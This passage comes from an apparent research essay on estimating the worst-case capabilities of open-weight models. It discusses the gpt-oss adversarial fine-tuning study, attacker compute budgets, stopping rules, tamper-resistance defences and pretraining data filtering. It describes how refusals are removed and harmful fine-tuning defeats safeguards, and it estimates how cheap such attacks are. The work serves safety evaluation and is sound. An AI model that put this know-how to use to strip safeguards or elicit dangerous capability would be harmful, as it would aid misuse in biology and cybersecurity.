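| The same, with browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Removing refusals accounted for 62.5 of the final 71.5 points on Gryphon. Browsing accounted for nearly all of the gain on tacit knowledge. The biology training added 4.6 points on Gryphon, 2.6 on ProtocolQA, 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench and 0.3 on tacit knowledge.

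The fully trained gpt-oss nearly matched o3 on tacit knowledge and Gryphon, but was 11 points behind on ProtocolQA and 6.5 behind on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues write that it scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, but their plot shows it one point lower, and OpenAI's model card also ranks o3 first. This difference is too small to affect the finding that gpt-oss is less capable than o3, which depends on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the two tests of finding mistakes in protocols.

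gpt-oss scored about the same as the three other open-weight models on Gryphon, though two of them scored slightly higher. It was about equal to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. It had a statistically significant lead on TroubleshootingBench even before fine-tuning, which is the clearest sign in these results that the release added some capability beyond what people could already download.

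The researchers drew 95% confidence intervals on their charts and noted that some intervals in the study are several points wide. A rough calculation that treats each question as a separate right-or-wrong trial gives the model's score an uncertainty of about 8 points either side of 28% on ProtocolQA, and about 12 points either side of 26% on the 52 questions of TroubleshootingBench. The expert baseline on ProtocolQA is 26 points higher than the model's score, well beyond what chance would explain. On TroubleshootingBench the gap is 11 points, and a different set of questions might have narrowed it considerably. However, experts and models answered the same questions, so the comparison is firmer than this calculation suggests.

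The choice of baseline also matters. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI reports 80% for the answers that experts most often chose, and 63% for an individual expert at the 80th percentile. The fine-tuned model scored 75.7%, which is below the first baseline but above the second. On ProtocolQA the choice makes no difference, because every model also scored below the median expert's 42%.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests covering pathogen work, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also set longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. OpenAI reports that over this wider range of work, gpt-oss was generally better than DeepSeek's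 model but less reliable and thorough than o3. Question-and-answer tests can evidently miss differences that appear in longer tasks.

Wallace and colleagues tried using more computation on each tacit-knowledge question by having several copies of the model answer it and taking the most common answer. Adding copies did not improve the score.

### The cybersecurity run

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system and find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. A computer can check the flag automatically, so these challenges suit reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a terminal with common security tools and a web browser, and used three separate sets of challenges:

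| Set | Challenges | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 264 at high-school and college level or without a difficulty label | The model learns from these |
| Early stopping | Cybench, a public benchmark, minus a few that overlapped with the other sets | The researchers use the scores to decide when to stop training |
| Held-out | Professional-level competition challenges | Final test |

Training for too long can make a model worse at new problems while it keeps improving on the ones it trained on, and testing it then would underestimate the maximum capability. The early-stopping set helps the evaluator decide when to stop training.

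The evaluator cannot use the same set for the final score, because the version that does best on it owes part of its score to luck. Suppose an evaluator saves 20 versions during training and tests each on 40 challenges, and all 20 would solve 40% of such challenges in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 54% on average. In a safety test, this mistake makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is better than making it look safer. But it could still block the release of a harmless model, or lead the evaluator to think training had worked when it had not.

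Solutions to many of the challenges are online, so the model could have used its browser to find them. The researchers used o3 to list websites that carried solutions and blocked those sites, along with any page containing a challenge's flag and most pages containing its name. They saw no cheating through the browser. The model may still have seen solutions in its original training, but remembering them would raise its score, so the test would overestimate its ability rather than underestimate it.

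OpenAI gave each model 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12, the estimated chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solved a challenge once in 16 attempts would score 75% on it, because 12 attempts drawn at random from the 16 would include the successful one three times in four. Pass@12 therefore gives substantial credit for occasional success, which is appropriate when estimating what a persistent attacker could do.

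Training improved the score on the professional challenges only slightly, and the new score was within the original model's confidence interval. OpenAI's model card puts the fine-tuned model 3 percentage points below o3. Wallace and colleagues describe their intervals as 95%, but the method they describe runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, which gives a 90% interval. The method also resamples the model's attempts but keeps the challenges fixed, so the intervals don't include uncertainty from the choice of challenges.

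The researchers also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack. In one, it had to move between several machines and exploit a series of weaknesses in an online shop. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success when they gave the models a rough plan, but OpenAI's model card reports none even with one.

A zero on any single range is limited evidence, because OpenAI ran 30 trials for each test. If a model fails all 30, its true success rate could still be almost 10% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with twelve tries would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Zeros on all five ranges are stronger evidence. If they represent 150 independent failures, the average success rate is probably below 2% per attempt.

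Wallace and colleagues also tried several ways to improve the model's performance. They used supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, first in their original wording and then reworded by gpt-oss to bring the text closer to its own style. In another experiment, gpt-oss proposed several next steps at each point and chose between them. No method added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

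Real attackers can keep trying until something works, so the researchers estimated how many attempts it would take to reach 75% on the professional challenges. They fitted this curve to their results:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for attempts that fail for the same reasons. When α is 1 the attempts are independent, and when it is smaller each further attempt helps less. If p were 10%, for example, reaching 75% would take 14 attempts with α at 1 and 174 with α at 0.5. The fitted curve gave an estimate of 367 attempts.

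That figure is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that success approaches 100% with enough attempts, and some challenges may be beyond the model however often it tries. Better training could also raise p and greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Wallace and colleagues point out that hundreds of attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers. Needing that many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network. The number of attempts therefore belongs in the adversary budget, and a reasonable limit depends on the kind of attack.

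### Why biology improved and cybersecurity hardly did

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, but neither helped much with cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of cases, and found information that helped it make progress in only 4%.

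The model usually failed challenges because it was generally weak at long tasks, not because it lacked knowledge of security. It wasted time on slow commands, misread tool output, ignored hints, or abandoned a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks with tools before the study, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on a few hundred more challenges made little difference.

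When the model could already use a skill freely, training improved it about as little in biology as in cybersecurity. The biology benchmarks ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench drew few refusals, and browsing helped little with either. Their scores rose by only 1.7 and 2.7 points from the original model to the fully trained one. The large gains in biology were mostly elicitation, since the model already had the knowledge or could look it up.

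The small gains have two possible explanations. The model may have been close to the most anyone could get from it within the budget, in which case the tested maximum is close to the true maximum and a small margin is enough. Or the training may have been too weak. For example, the protocols with planted mistakes came from another model rather than from real mistakes scientists had made in the laboratory, and better data might have raised ProtocolQA by much more than 2.6 points. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the difference matters because o3's clearest lead was in finding mistakes in protocols.

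### From the scores to the release decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new capability in biology but would not substantially advance what was already available. The study's weaknesses affect the first conclusion, about the model's absolute capability, differently from the second, about what the release adds.

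The marginal claim is cautious, because the researchers did not fine-tune the three open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss. Once gpt-oss's refusals had been removed, browsing and biology training raised its score by 5.7 points on ProtocolQA, 8.7 on tacit knowledge and 2.0 on TroubleshootingBench. With the same gains, DeepSeek's model would have overtaken gpt-oss on ProtocolQA, Kimi K2 would have overtaken it on tacit knowledge, and its lead over DeepSeek's model on TroubleshootingBench would have shrunk from 7.3 points to 5.3. Nobody knows whether the other models would have gained as much, but assuming equal gains is at least as reasonable as assuming none.

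If fine-tuning would have raised the other models' scores as much as this calculation assumes, their worst cases were higher than anyone had measured, and Kimi K2 would have passed the 80% expert baseline on tacit knowledge.

The fact that other models were not fine-tuned does not support the absolute claim, which depends on how the altered gpt-oss compares with o3. Here the likely errors would understate the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and left out important skills. For instance, the cybersecurity data had many cryptography challenges but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were also simple. Other researchers had improved results by splitting a task among several copies of a model, and an attacker could also combine different models or add specialised security software. They also did no further pretraining,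 the training on large amounts of text that gives a model most of its knowledge, although OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in the original model's training.

Each of these omissions could make S′ too low, and the study does not estimate by how much. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds. To turn them into an upper bound, OpenAI would have needed to state a margin m and defend it. On ProtocolQA, gpt-oss scored 11 points below o3, so it would still be the weaker model on that test if the omissions together lowered its score by less than 11 points. On TroubleshootingBench the gap was only 6.5 points. On tacit knowledge and Gryphon it was so small that a slightly better attack would have put gpt-oss ahead of o3. Being ahead on those two tests would not by itself make a model High, but OpenAI could no longer have argued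 simply that gpt-oss was the weaker model.

The tests also measure harm only indirectly. Wallace and colleagues note that most of them are harmless questions about steps where an attacker might get stuck, and that a model's risk may also depend on how easy it is to run or fine-tune and how often it makes things up. A model that runs on one GPU could attract more misuse than a slightly better model that needs a server. In the 2025 version of the abstract, they wrote that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the ICLR version, they instead end the abstract by saying they believe the net new harm from the release is limited. That claim needs assumptions about attackers and their alternatives that capability scores do not provide.

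These models and scores date from 2025, and both open and closed models have advanced a long way since, so the scores don't show what people can do with current models. OpenAI first used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they were released partway through the study, too late to be included in SecureBio's tests. By then OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, which it released in July 2025, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach that level.

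## How much compute to allow

Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. Other studies limit the attacker by training steps, tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes) or floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic of training. The same budget can seem large or tiny depending on the unit used to state it.

| Unit | What it counts | What it hides |
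|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Updates to the weights | The amount of text behind each update, and how far each one moves the weights |
| Tokens | Text that passes through the model in training | The size of the model, and whether the text is new or repeated |
| FLOP | Arithmetic | Memory needs, idle hardware and failed runs |
| GPU-hours | Time on the chips | The type of chip, and how well the software uses it |
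| Dollars | The bill | The date, the supplier's discount and the staff's wages |
| Share of original training compute | Size relative to the base model's own training | The absolute amount |

Step counts are the least informative measure on their own. In the attacks that *A Few Steps Further* describes, each step covers eight examples of up to 512 tokens, or at most about 4,000 tokens. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained on 768 attempts per step, each up to 16,384 tokens long, for a total of up to 12.6 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many. A step's effect also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The runs in *A Few Steps Further* began with a rate of zero, so their first step did not change the model.

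In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) prefer to measure compute in GPU-hours, because that is what an attacker pays for. They replace parts of a model with deeper networks that behave almost identically in use but take more memory and time to train, so an attacker needs more GPU-hours to train on the same number of tokens. They define the compute needed to reach a target score as the amount used by the most efficient strategy, including trial runs to find good settings. An evaluator who reaches a score with 10,000 GPU-hours has therefore shown only that it takes no more than that, and a more skilful attacker may need far fewer.

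The dollar cost of a given share of the original training compute varies widely between models. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the original training compute. At the prices assumed below, the same share would cost nearly $8 million for a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and about $78,000 for one that took 10²⁴ FLOP.

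An attacker's main constraint is usually money, so it makes sense to set the budget in dollars, at prices on a stated date, and convert it into GPU-hours and FLOP with stated assumptions. The evaluator should still publish the number of steps, batch size and learning rate, because nobody can repeat the runs without them.

### From tokens to dollars

Researchers usually estimate training compute with a rule that *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) traces to work from 2020:

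C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out the update takes about four more. Training only an adapter saves up to a third of this, because the computer can skip the updates for the frozen weights.

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and N then means the active weights. Inkling, an open-weight model, has 975 billion weights, of which 41 billion are active, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Suppose an attacker trains a model of this size on 300 million tokens, a quantity that researchers have used to attack models trained on filtered data:

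6 × (4.1 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

If each GPU does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run takes about 184,500 GPU-seconds, or 51 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, it costs about $154. A million dollars buys 333,000 GPU-hours, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 6,500 times the compute of this run.

Both assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The assumed speed is about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100 chip, and a small team training a complicated model may get much less. The Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites Silicon Data figures that put H100 rental at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 by August. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, the cloud provider Nebius set its hourly list price at $4.50 for the H100 and $5.40 for the newer H200 from 1 October. At $5.40,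 the same run would cost about $277, still a trivial sum for a skilled group.

The attacker also needs enough GPUs to hold the model. Thinking Machines Lab gives a minimum of 2 terabytes of GPU memory, or 16 H200s, to run Inkling at its standard 16-bit precision. Training needs more. Full fine-tuning with the usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 15.6 terabytes, which would fill more than 110 H200s. Training an adapter avoids most of that extra memory, so a cluster somewhat larger than 16 H200s should be enough. The 51 GPU-hours would take just over three hours on 16 H200s, which would rent for about $86 an hour at Nebius's list price. A hobbyist couldn't do this on their own computer but could afford to rent the hardware.

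At these rates, a million dollars would buy supervised training on about 2 trillion tokens. No collection of text on a dangerous subject is close to that large, so the attacker would have to repeat the same material, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* notes that each additional pass improves the model less. An attacker with that much money would probably spend most of it on reinforcement learning or on trying many methods.

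Reinforcement learning uses up compute much faster than supervised training. The model has to generate its own attempts, one token at a time, before it can learn from them, and Khatri and colleagues set aside some of their GPUs just for that. In supervised training the model learns from every token of the answer, whereas their attempts on mathematics problems, each with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning, earned a reward only for the final answer. Many attempts also teach the model nothing, because Khatri and colleagues generated 16 attempts per problem and a problem contributes no update when all 16 get the same reward. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, all 16 attempts will fail about 85% of the time.

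Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with only 8 billion weights. At $3 an hour, that would cost $300,000, though they used GB200 chips, which cost more to rent than an H100. A million dollars would pay for about three of these runs, compared with 6,500 of the supervised runs above.

### Score against compute

To see whether more training would raise the score, the evaluator should measure the model at several compute levels, each a fixed multiple of the last, and plot the score against the logarithm of compute. In this invented example two models both reach 48 on a test where 60 counts as dangerous:

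| GPU-hours | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a flattening curve | 8 | 35 | 44 | 47 | 48 |
| Model with a rising curve | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 |

The adversary budget is $1 million, or about 333,000 GPU-hours. The flattening model's gains fall by two thirds at each level, and if they keep falling at that rate, its score will never pass 48.5. The rising model gains 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so it would reach 60 at 300,000 GPU-hours, which is within the budget. The evaluator can claim that the flattening model will probably stay below the threshold for this adversary and this training method, but can't claim the same for the rising model.

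Plotting the same results on an ordinary linear axis can hide the difference. The rising model gains its first 18 points in the first third of such a chart and its last 6 over the remaining two thirds, so its curve appears to level off. Wallace and colleagues plotted gpt-oss's biology scores against training steps on a linear axis, which makes it hard to judge by eye whether the scores had stopped improving.

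A common check in research on adversarial attacks is to double the attacker's effort and see whether the attack succeeds more often. *A Few Steps Further* takes this advice from a 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues, who add that few realistic attackers could make 100 attempts but not 1,000. Doubling is a weak test for a slowly rising curve, though. The rising model above would gain only 3.6 points from doubling, which chance could easily hide on a test of 100 questions, but it would gain 12 points from a tenfold increase.

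The evaluator can turn this into a stopping rule. Let C₁ be the largest amount of compute tested and C₂ the most the adversary could use. Let g be the largest gain per tenfold increase that the results allow, including an allowance for chance. As long as gains don't speed up later, the evaluator can stop once

S′ + g × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁) < T

The flattening model gained 4 points over its last tenfold increase in compute. With 3 points allowed for chance, its g is 7, while the rising model's is 15. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 GPU-hours could therefore take them to 55 and 63, respectively. The evaluator can stop testing the first model but must either continue testing the second or limit the claim to a smaller budget. The evaluator should fix the rule before training, because almost any noisy curve has a flat stretch where it would be convenient to stop.

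Khatri and colleagues offer some evidence that people can forecast such curves. They describe the average reward R after compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting reward, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B a measure of how steeply it improves. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the remaining 50,000 followed the forecast closely. Based on three repeated runs, they estimated the uncertainty in A at about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their forecasts extended to only two or three times the compute used for the fit, on mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. An evaluator who tests with $30,000 and makes a claim about $1 million is extrapolating much further.

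The ceiling also depends as much on the training method as on the model. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's last layer more precisely. Larger batches and longer answers gave lower scores early in training but higher scores by the end. A flat curve therefore shows that one method has stopped helping, but another might still improve the score.

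An evaluator also cannot safely assume that a new model will improve with fine-tuning compute at the same rate as an older one. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models from pretraining on games through reinforcement learning on puzzles, keeping the models small so that it was practical to vary each stage. Models with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning, and a language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. A newer base model may therefore gain more from the same attack than its predecessor did.

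The choice of score also matters. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning kept raising the chance of solving a puzzle on one try, while for the larger models the chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries hardly changed. An evaluator who plots only the single-try score could mistake greater reliability for a new ability, but plotting only the 16-try score could hide a gain in reliability that matters to an attacker who gets one chance.

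### Gains that arrive late

The stopping rule fails if a model improves suddenly after a long period without progress. Researchers call this "grokking", and Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that found it on some problems during reinforcement learning.

Even the smooth curve above can look flat at the start. With B equal to 2, close to the value Khatri and colleagues found for their own method, a model has made 1% of its eventual gain at a tenth of C_mid, half at C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. An evaluator who stopped at a tenth of C_mid might conclude that training didn't work, even though using a hundred times as much compute would bring nearly all the improvement. Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because including them made the forecasts less stable.

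Rare successes can cause the same problem. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 attempts contains a success less than 2% of the time, so reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward. Training can speed up once successes become more common. The evaluator can shorten the slow phase by first training the model on worked solutions or by giving credit for partial progress. Partial credit may also reveal improvement before the main score rises.

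A plateau after a clear rise is therefore better evidence than a score that never moved. If the score never moved, the evaluator needs at least one run that uses the full budget, and should report the result as a failure to find an effect rather than as a ceiling.

### When the attacker trains for longer

*A Few Steps Further* shows how a short attack can mislead. It surveys 15 defences that developers build into a model before release to make harmful fine-tuning fail. Some aim to stop the model learning harmful behaviour, and others to make it lose its general ability if someone tries to teach it that behaviour. The paper argues that all 15 prepare the model only for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a few simulated training steps, and leave it unprotected once an attacker goes further.

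The researchers applied six defences to four models of 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. In each run they trained an adapter on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three passes, or 3,375 steps. Repeating this at three learning rates gave 72 runs on defended models, and they attacked the undefended originals in the same way. At 21 points in each run they measured general ability and how useful the model's answers to harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

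All 72 defended models ended up more harmful than at release, by 0.372 on average. The harmfulness score of Llama 2 with the Vaccine defence rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate, and the model's general ability improved too. An evaluator who stopped while the score was still near 0.013 would have called the defence a success. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference by the end.

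The defence VAA was the one clear exception. It kept Zephyr's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but left the model with much less general ability than the original (0.425 against 0.664). On Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness under VAA peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as the model lost general ability, so the last checkpoint can understate the danger.

The researchers ran each attack only once, used one dataset, and measured harmful answers to ordinary prompts rather than expert-level dangerous ability. They also varied only the length of training, which if anything makes the result more worrying, because a real attacker could also change the data or the method.

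Even the full attack processed at most 13.8 million tokens, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for a model with 8 billion weights. At the speed and price assumed earlier, that takes less than half a GPU-hour and costs about $1.40. A million dollars would buy roughly 700,000 times as much compute. Zephyr's resistance under VAA is therefore no evidence about what a well-funded group could do to the same model.

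Claims about other defences have the same problem. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a finding that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) shows that attacks without fine-tuning can also get past defences of this kind by drawing out knowledge the model still has. A limit on training compute doesn't exclude these attacks, so the evaluator should include them as the first point on the curve, where training compute is zero.

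Nobody has shown how the compute needed to remove a model's safeguards grows with the model's size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed earlier work and found no reported trend with size in how easily harmful fine-tuning removes safeguards. Its own measurements were of the opposite task, making models safer. For one family of small text classifiers, the compute needed to resist attacks grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. An evaluator cannot assume that removing safeguards follows the same rule, and has to run the attack on the model the developer plans to release.

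### Allowing for cheaper training

A fixed sum usually buys more each year, partly because better methods reach the same result with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates of this progress. One is 3.2 times a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), based on the falling price of running open-weight models and adjusted for cheaper hardware. Another is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halves every 8.4 months, or improves 2.7 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks on one scale and reaches a higher but very uncertain estimate, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives as about 6 times a year.

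Progress of 3 times a year compounds to 9 times over two years, and progress of 6 times a year compounds to 36 times. If a safety claim needs to last two years, the evaluator should therefore allow for an adversary who can by then do with $1 million what would cost $9 million to $36 million today.

None of these estimates comes from fine-tuning, and the figure for fine-tuning could be lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and data. Someone adapting an existing model cannot make either change, because the model's design and original training are already fixed. The paper also finds that progress has been much slower at small scales, perhaps only 20-fold over ten years for runs of 10¹⁶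 FLOP.

The figure could also be higher. According to *Badllama 3*, the computing time needed to remove refusals fell well over a hundredfold between 2022 and 2024. Some improvements raise the ceiling instead of saving compute, as the more precise calculations did for Khatri and colleagues. Multiplying the compute budget doesn't cover those improvements, so the evaluator has to allow for them in the margin m.

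Hardware normally adds to the effect. *From AGI to ASI* puts the long-run growth in computing per dollar at about 1.5 times a year, but rental prices rose in 2026. Two news reports using the same price data give different figures. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* has the H100 up 35% since January and the H200 up 160%, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) has them up 54% and 143%. If prices stayed 50% higher for the whole two years, the allowance would shrink from 9–36 times to 6–24 times. Prices could just as easily fall again, so it would be unwise to count on the smaller allowance.

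The allowance makes a large difference for both invented models. The rising model gains 12 points per tenfold increase, so two years of progress would add 11 to 19 points to a score that already reaches the threshold. Even the flattening model would fail the stopping rule if the evaluator tested it only up to 30,000 GPU-hours. The budget and the allowance together are 100 to 400 times that amount, so with g at 7 the possible score is 62 to 66. If the evaluator spends $900,000 to continue to 300,000 GPU-hours and the score rises only to 48.4, the gain over the last tenfold increase is 0.4 points. With the same allowance for chance, g falls to 3.4, and the possible score after two years is 52 to 54. The longer test barely changes the tested maximum, but it lets the developer make a two-year claim that the shorter test could not support.

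## What data to assume an adapter has

An attacker gains little from any amount of computing if the training text is unrelated to the dangerous task. Good text can also cost far more than the computing. The Heron-1 claim allows its adversary 20,000 examples written by hired biologists. At half an hour per example and $100 an hour, they would cost $1 million. If each example is 1,000 tokens long, training a model with 41 billion active weights on the full set once takes about 3.4 GPU-hours, or $10.

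How much the data matters depends on what the attacker wants to change. Removing refusals can take as few as ten examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model can comply with a request or write something toxic without precise knowledge, whereas it learns scientific facts from a small share of its training documents. They found that models other researchers had trained on data with toxic text filtered out did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

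To elicit an ability, the attacker needs examples that resemble the task. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 14 million tokens of chemistry textbooks and, separately, on 9.7 million tokens of harmless chemistry answers from a stronger model. Training on the textbooks slightly lowered its score on dangerous chemistry tasks, while training on the answers closed 39% of the gap to the stronger model. The textbook run used more text, so compute doesn't explain the difference. The textbooks did not resemble the tasks, and a model of that size may also have had little to learn from school and undergraduate material.

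To add a capability that a model lacks, an adapter needs data containing the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained biology-filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the models' knowledge of biological threats did not improve.

### A ladder of data access

An evaluator can describe the adversary's data as a ladder, where each rung includes everything below it.

| Data the adapter has | Who can get it | What the evaluator should test |
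|---|---|---|
| Public datasets and papers | Anyone | Fine-tune on all relevant public data, including whatever the developer filtered out, then test with and without documents to consult |
| Text from stronger models | Anyone with an account or a downloaded model | Fine-tune on answers from the strongest model available, and repeat with older ones to see the trend |
| Examples written by experts | A group with money and contacts | Commission a small set, train on increasing portions of it and extrapolate the gain |
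| Proprietary or restricted data | Companies, laboratories and states | Borrow such data under secure conditions, or state that the claim excludes it |

On the lowest rung, where an adapter has only public data, the developer has an advantage because it knows which documents its filter removed. It can fine-tune the model on all of them in one run, while an attacker would have to find them. If the model still scores well below the danger threshold, the developer has good evidence that adapters with only public data won't reach it either.

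### Giving back what the developer filtered out

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, to see whether a model that never learned about biological threats would be hard to teach later. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and marked as suspect any training document containing at least two of them. Their strong filter removed every suspect document, about 8.4% of those in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Their weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it used a small classifier to keep suspect documents that looked harmless, and removed about 5%. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training.

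WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological threats. The filtered models scored at about chance on a version that does not list the answer options, and their general ability did not suffer.

The researchers then attacked the models by training them on two passes through the same 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs changed every weight and two used LoRA. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best safeguards added after pretraining.

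Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of a 10,000-step training run at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues write that their models resist attacks up to that length, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat it as enough training to restore the lost performance. Either way, compute is a weak barrier, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

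They place more hope in the difficulty of getting the data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, but admit that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dangerous dataset relates to what a model learns from it. Casper and colleagues likewise leave open whether data is a bottleneck. Much of the expense is in finding, sorting and checking documents, which language models do more cheaply every year.

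The protection also failed when the prompt supplied the information the model needed. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions, each answerable from the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when the dangerous subject comes up, prevented this. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstracts.

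A test without a search tool or documents can therefore badly underestimate what a filtered model can do. It is less clear how far documents can replace knowledge in harder work. A model can easily pick an answer out of an abstract, but planning an experiment requires knowing what to look for. Casper and colleagues knew of no test that gave search tools to large models with and without expertise in a subject and compared them on complex tasks.

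### Why filtering seemed to do little in gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of roughly halving several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by comparing the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that scores about the same on general tests but whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. They removed the refusals from both models. Gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. It should have done worse if the halving had worked.

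The simplest explanation is that half of a dataset still covers most of what the whole contains. Suppose a model's biology score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in biology text. Halving the text would then lower the score by only 3 points, a drop that other differences between two separately built models could easily hide. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the text on their subject and compared models that differed only in the filter, so the effect was larger and easier to detect.

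The choice of tests may also have affected the results. WMDP-Bio mostly tests specific facts, which a model is unlikely to know unless it saw them in training. To answer a question about a failed experiment, a model can rely more on general science, which OpenAI left in the training data. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering depends on how developers do it, and complain that developers seldom report in model cards how much data they removed.

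Model size is a less convincing explanation. A larger model might infer the missing knowledge from the data that remains, but Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering hurt larger protein models more, because the unfiltered models gained more from their size. However, their largest model had 3 billion weights, while gpt-oss has about 117 billion.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may get no quick gains by training gpt-oss on more biology text. This is reasonable for the kind of text OpenAI halved, but it doesn't follow for the hazardous documents OpenAI filtered out, because the comparison didn't cover them.

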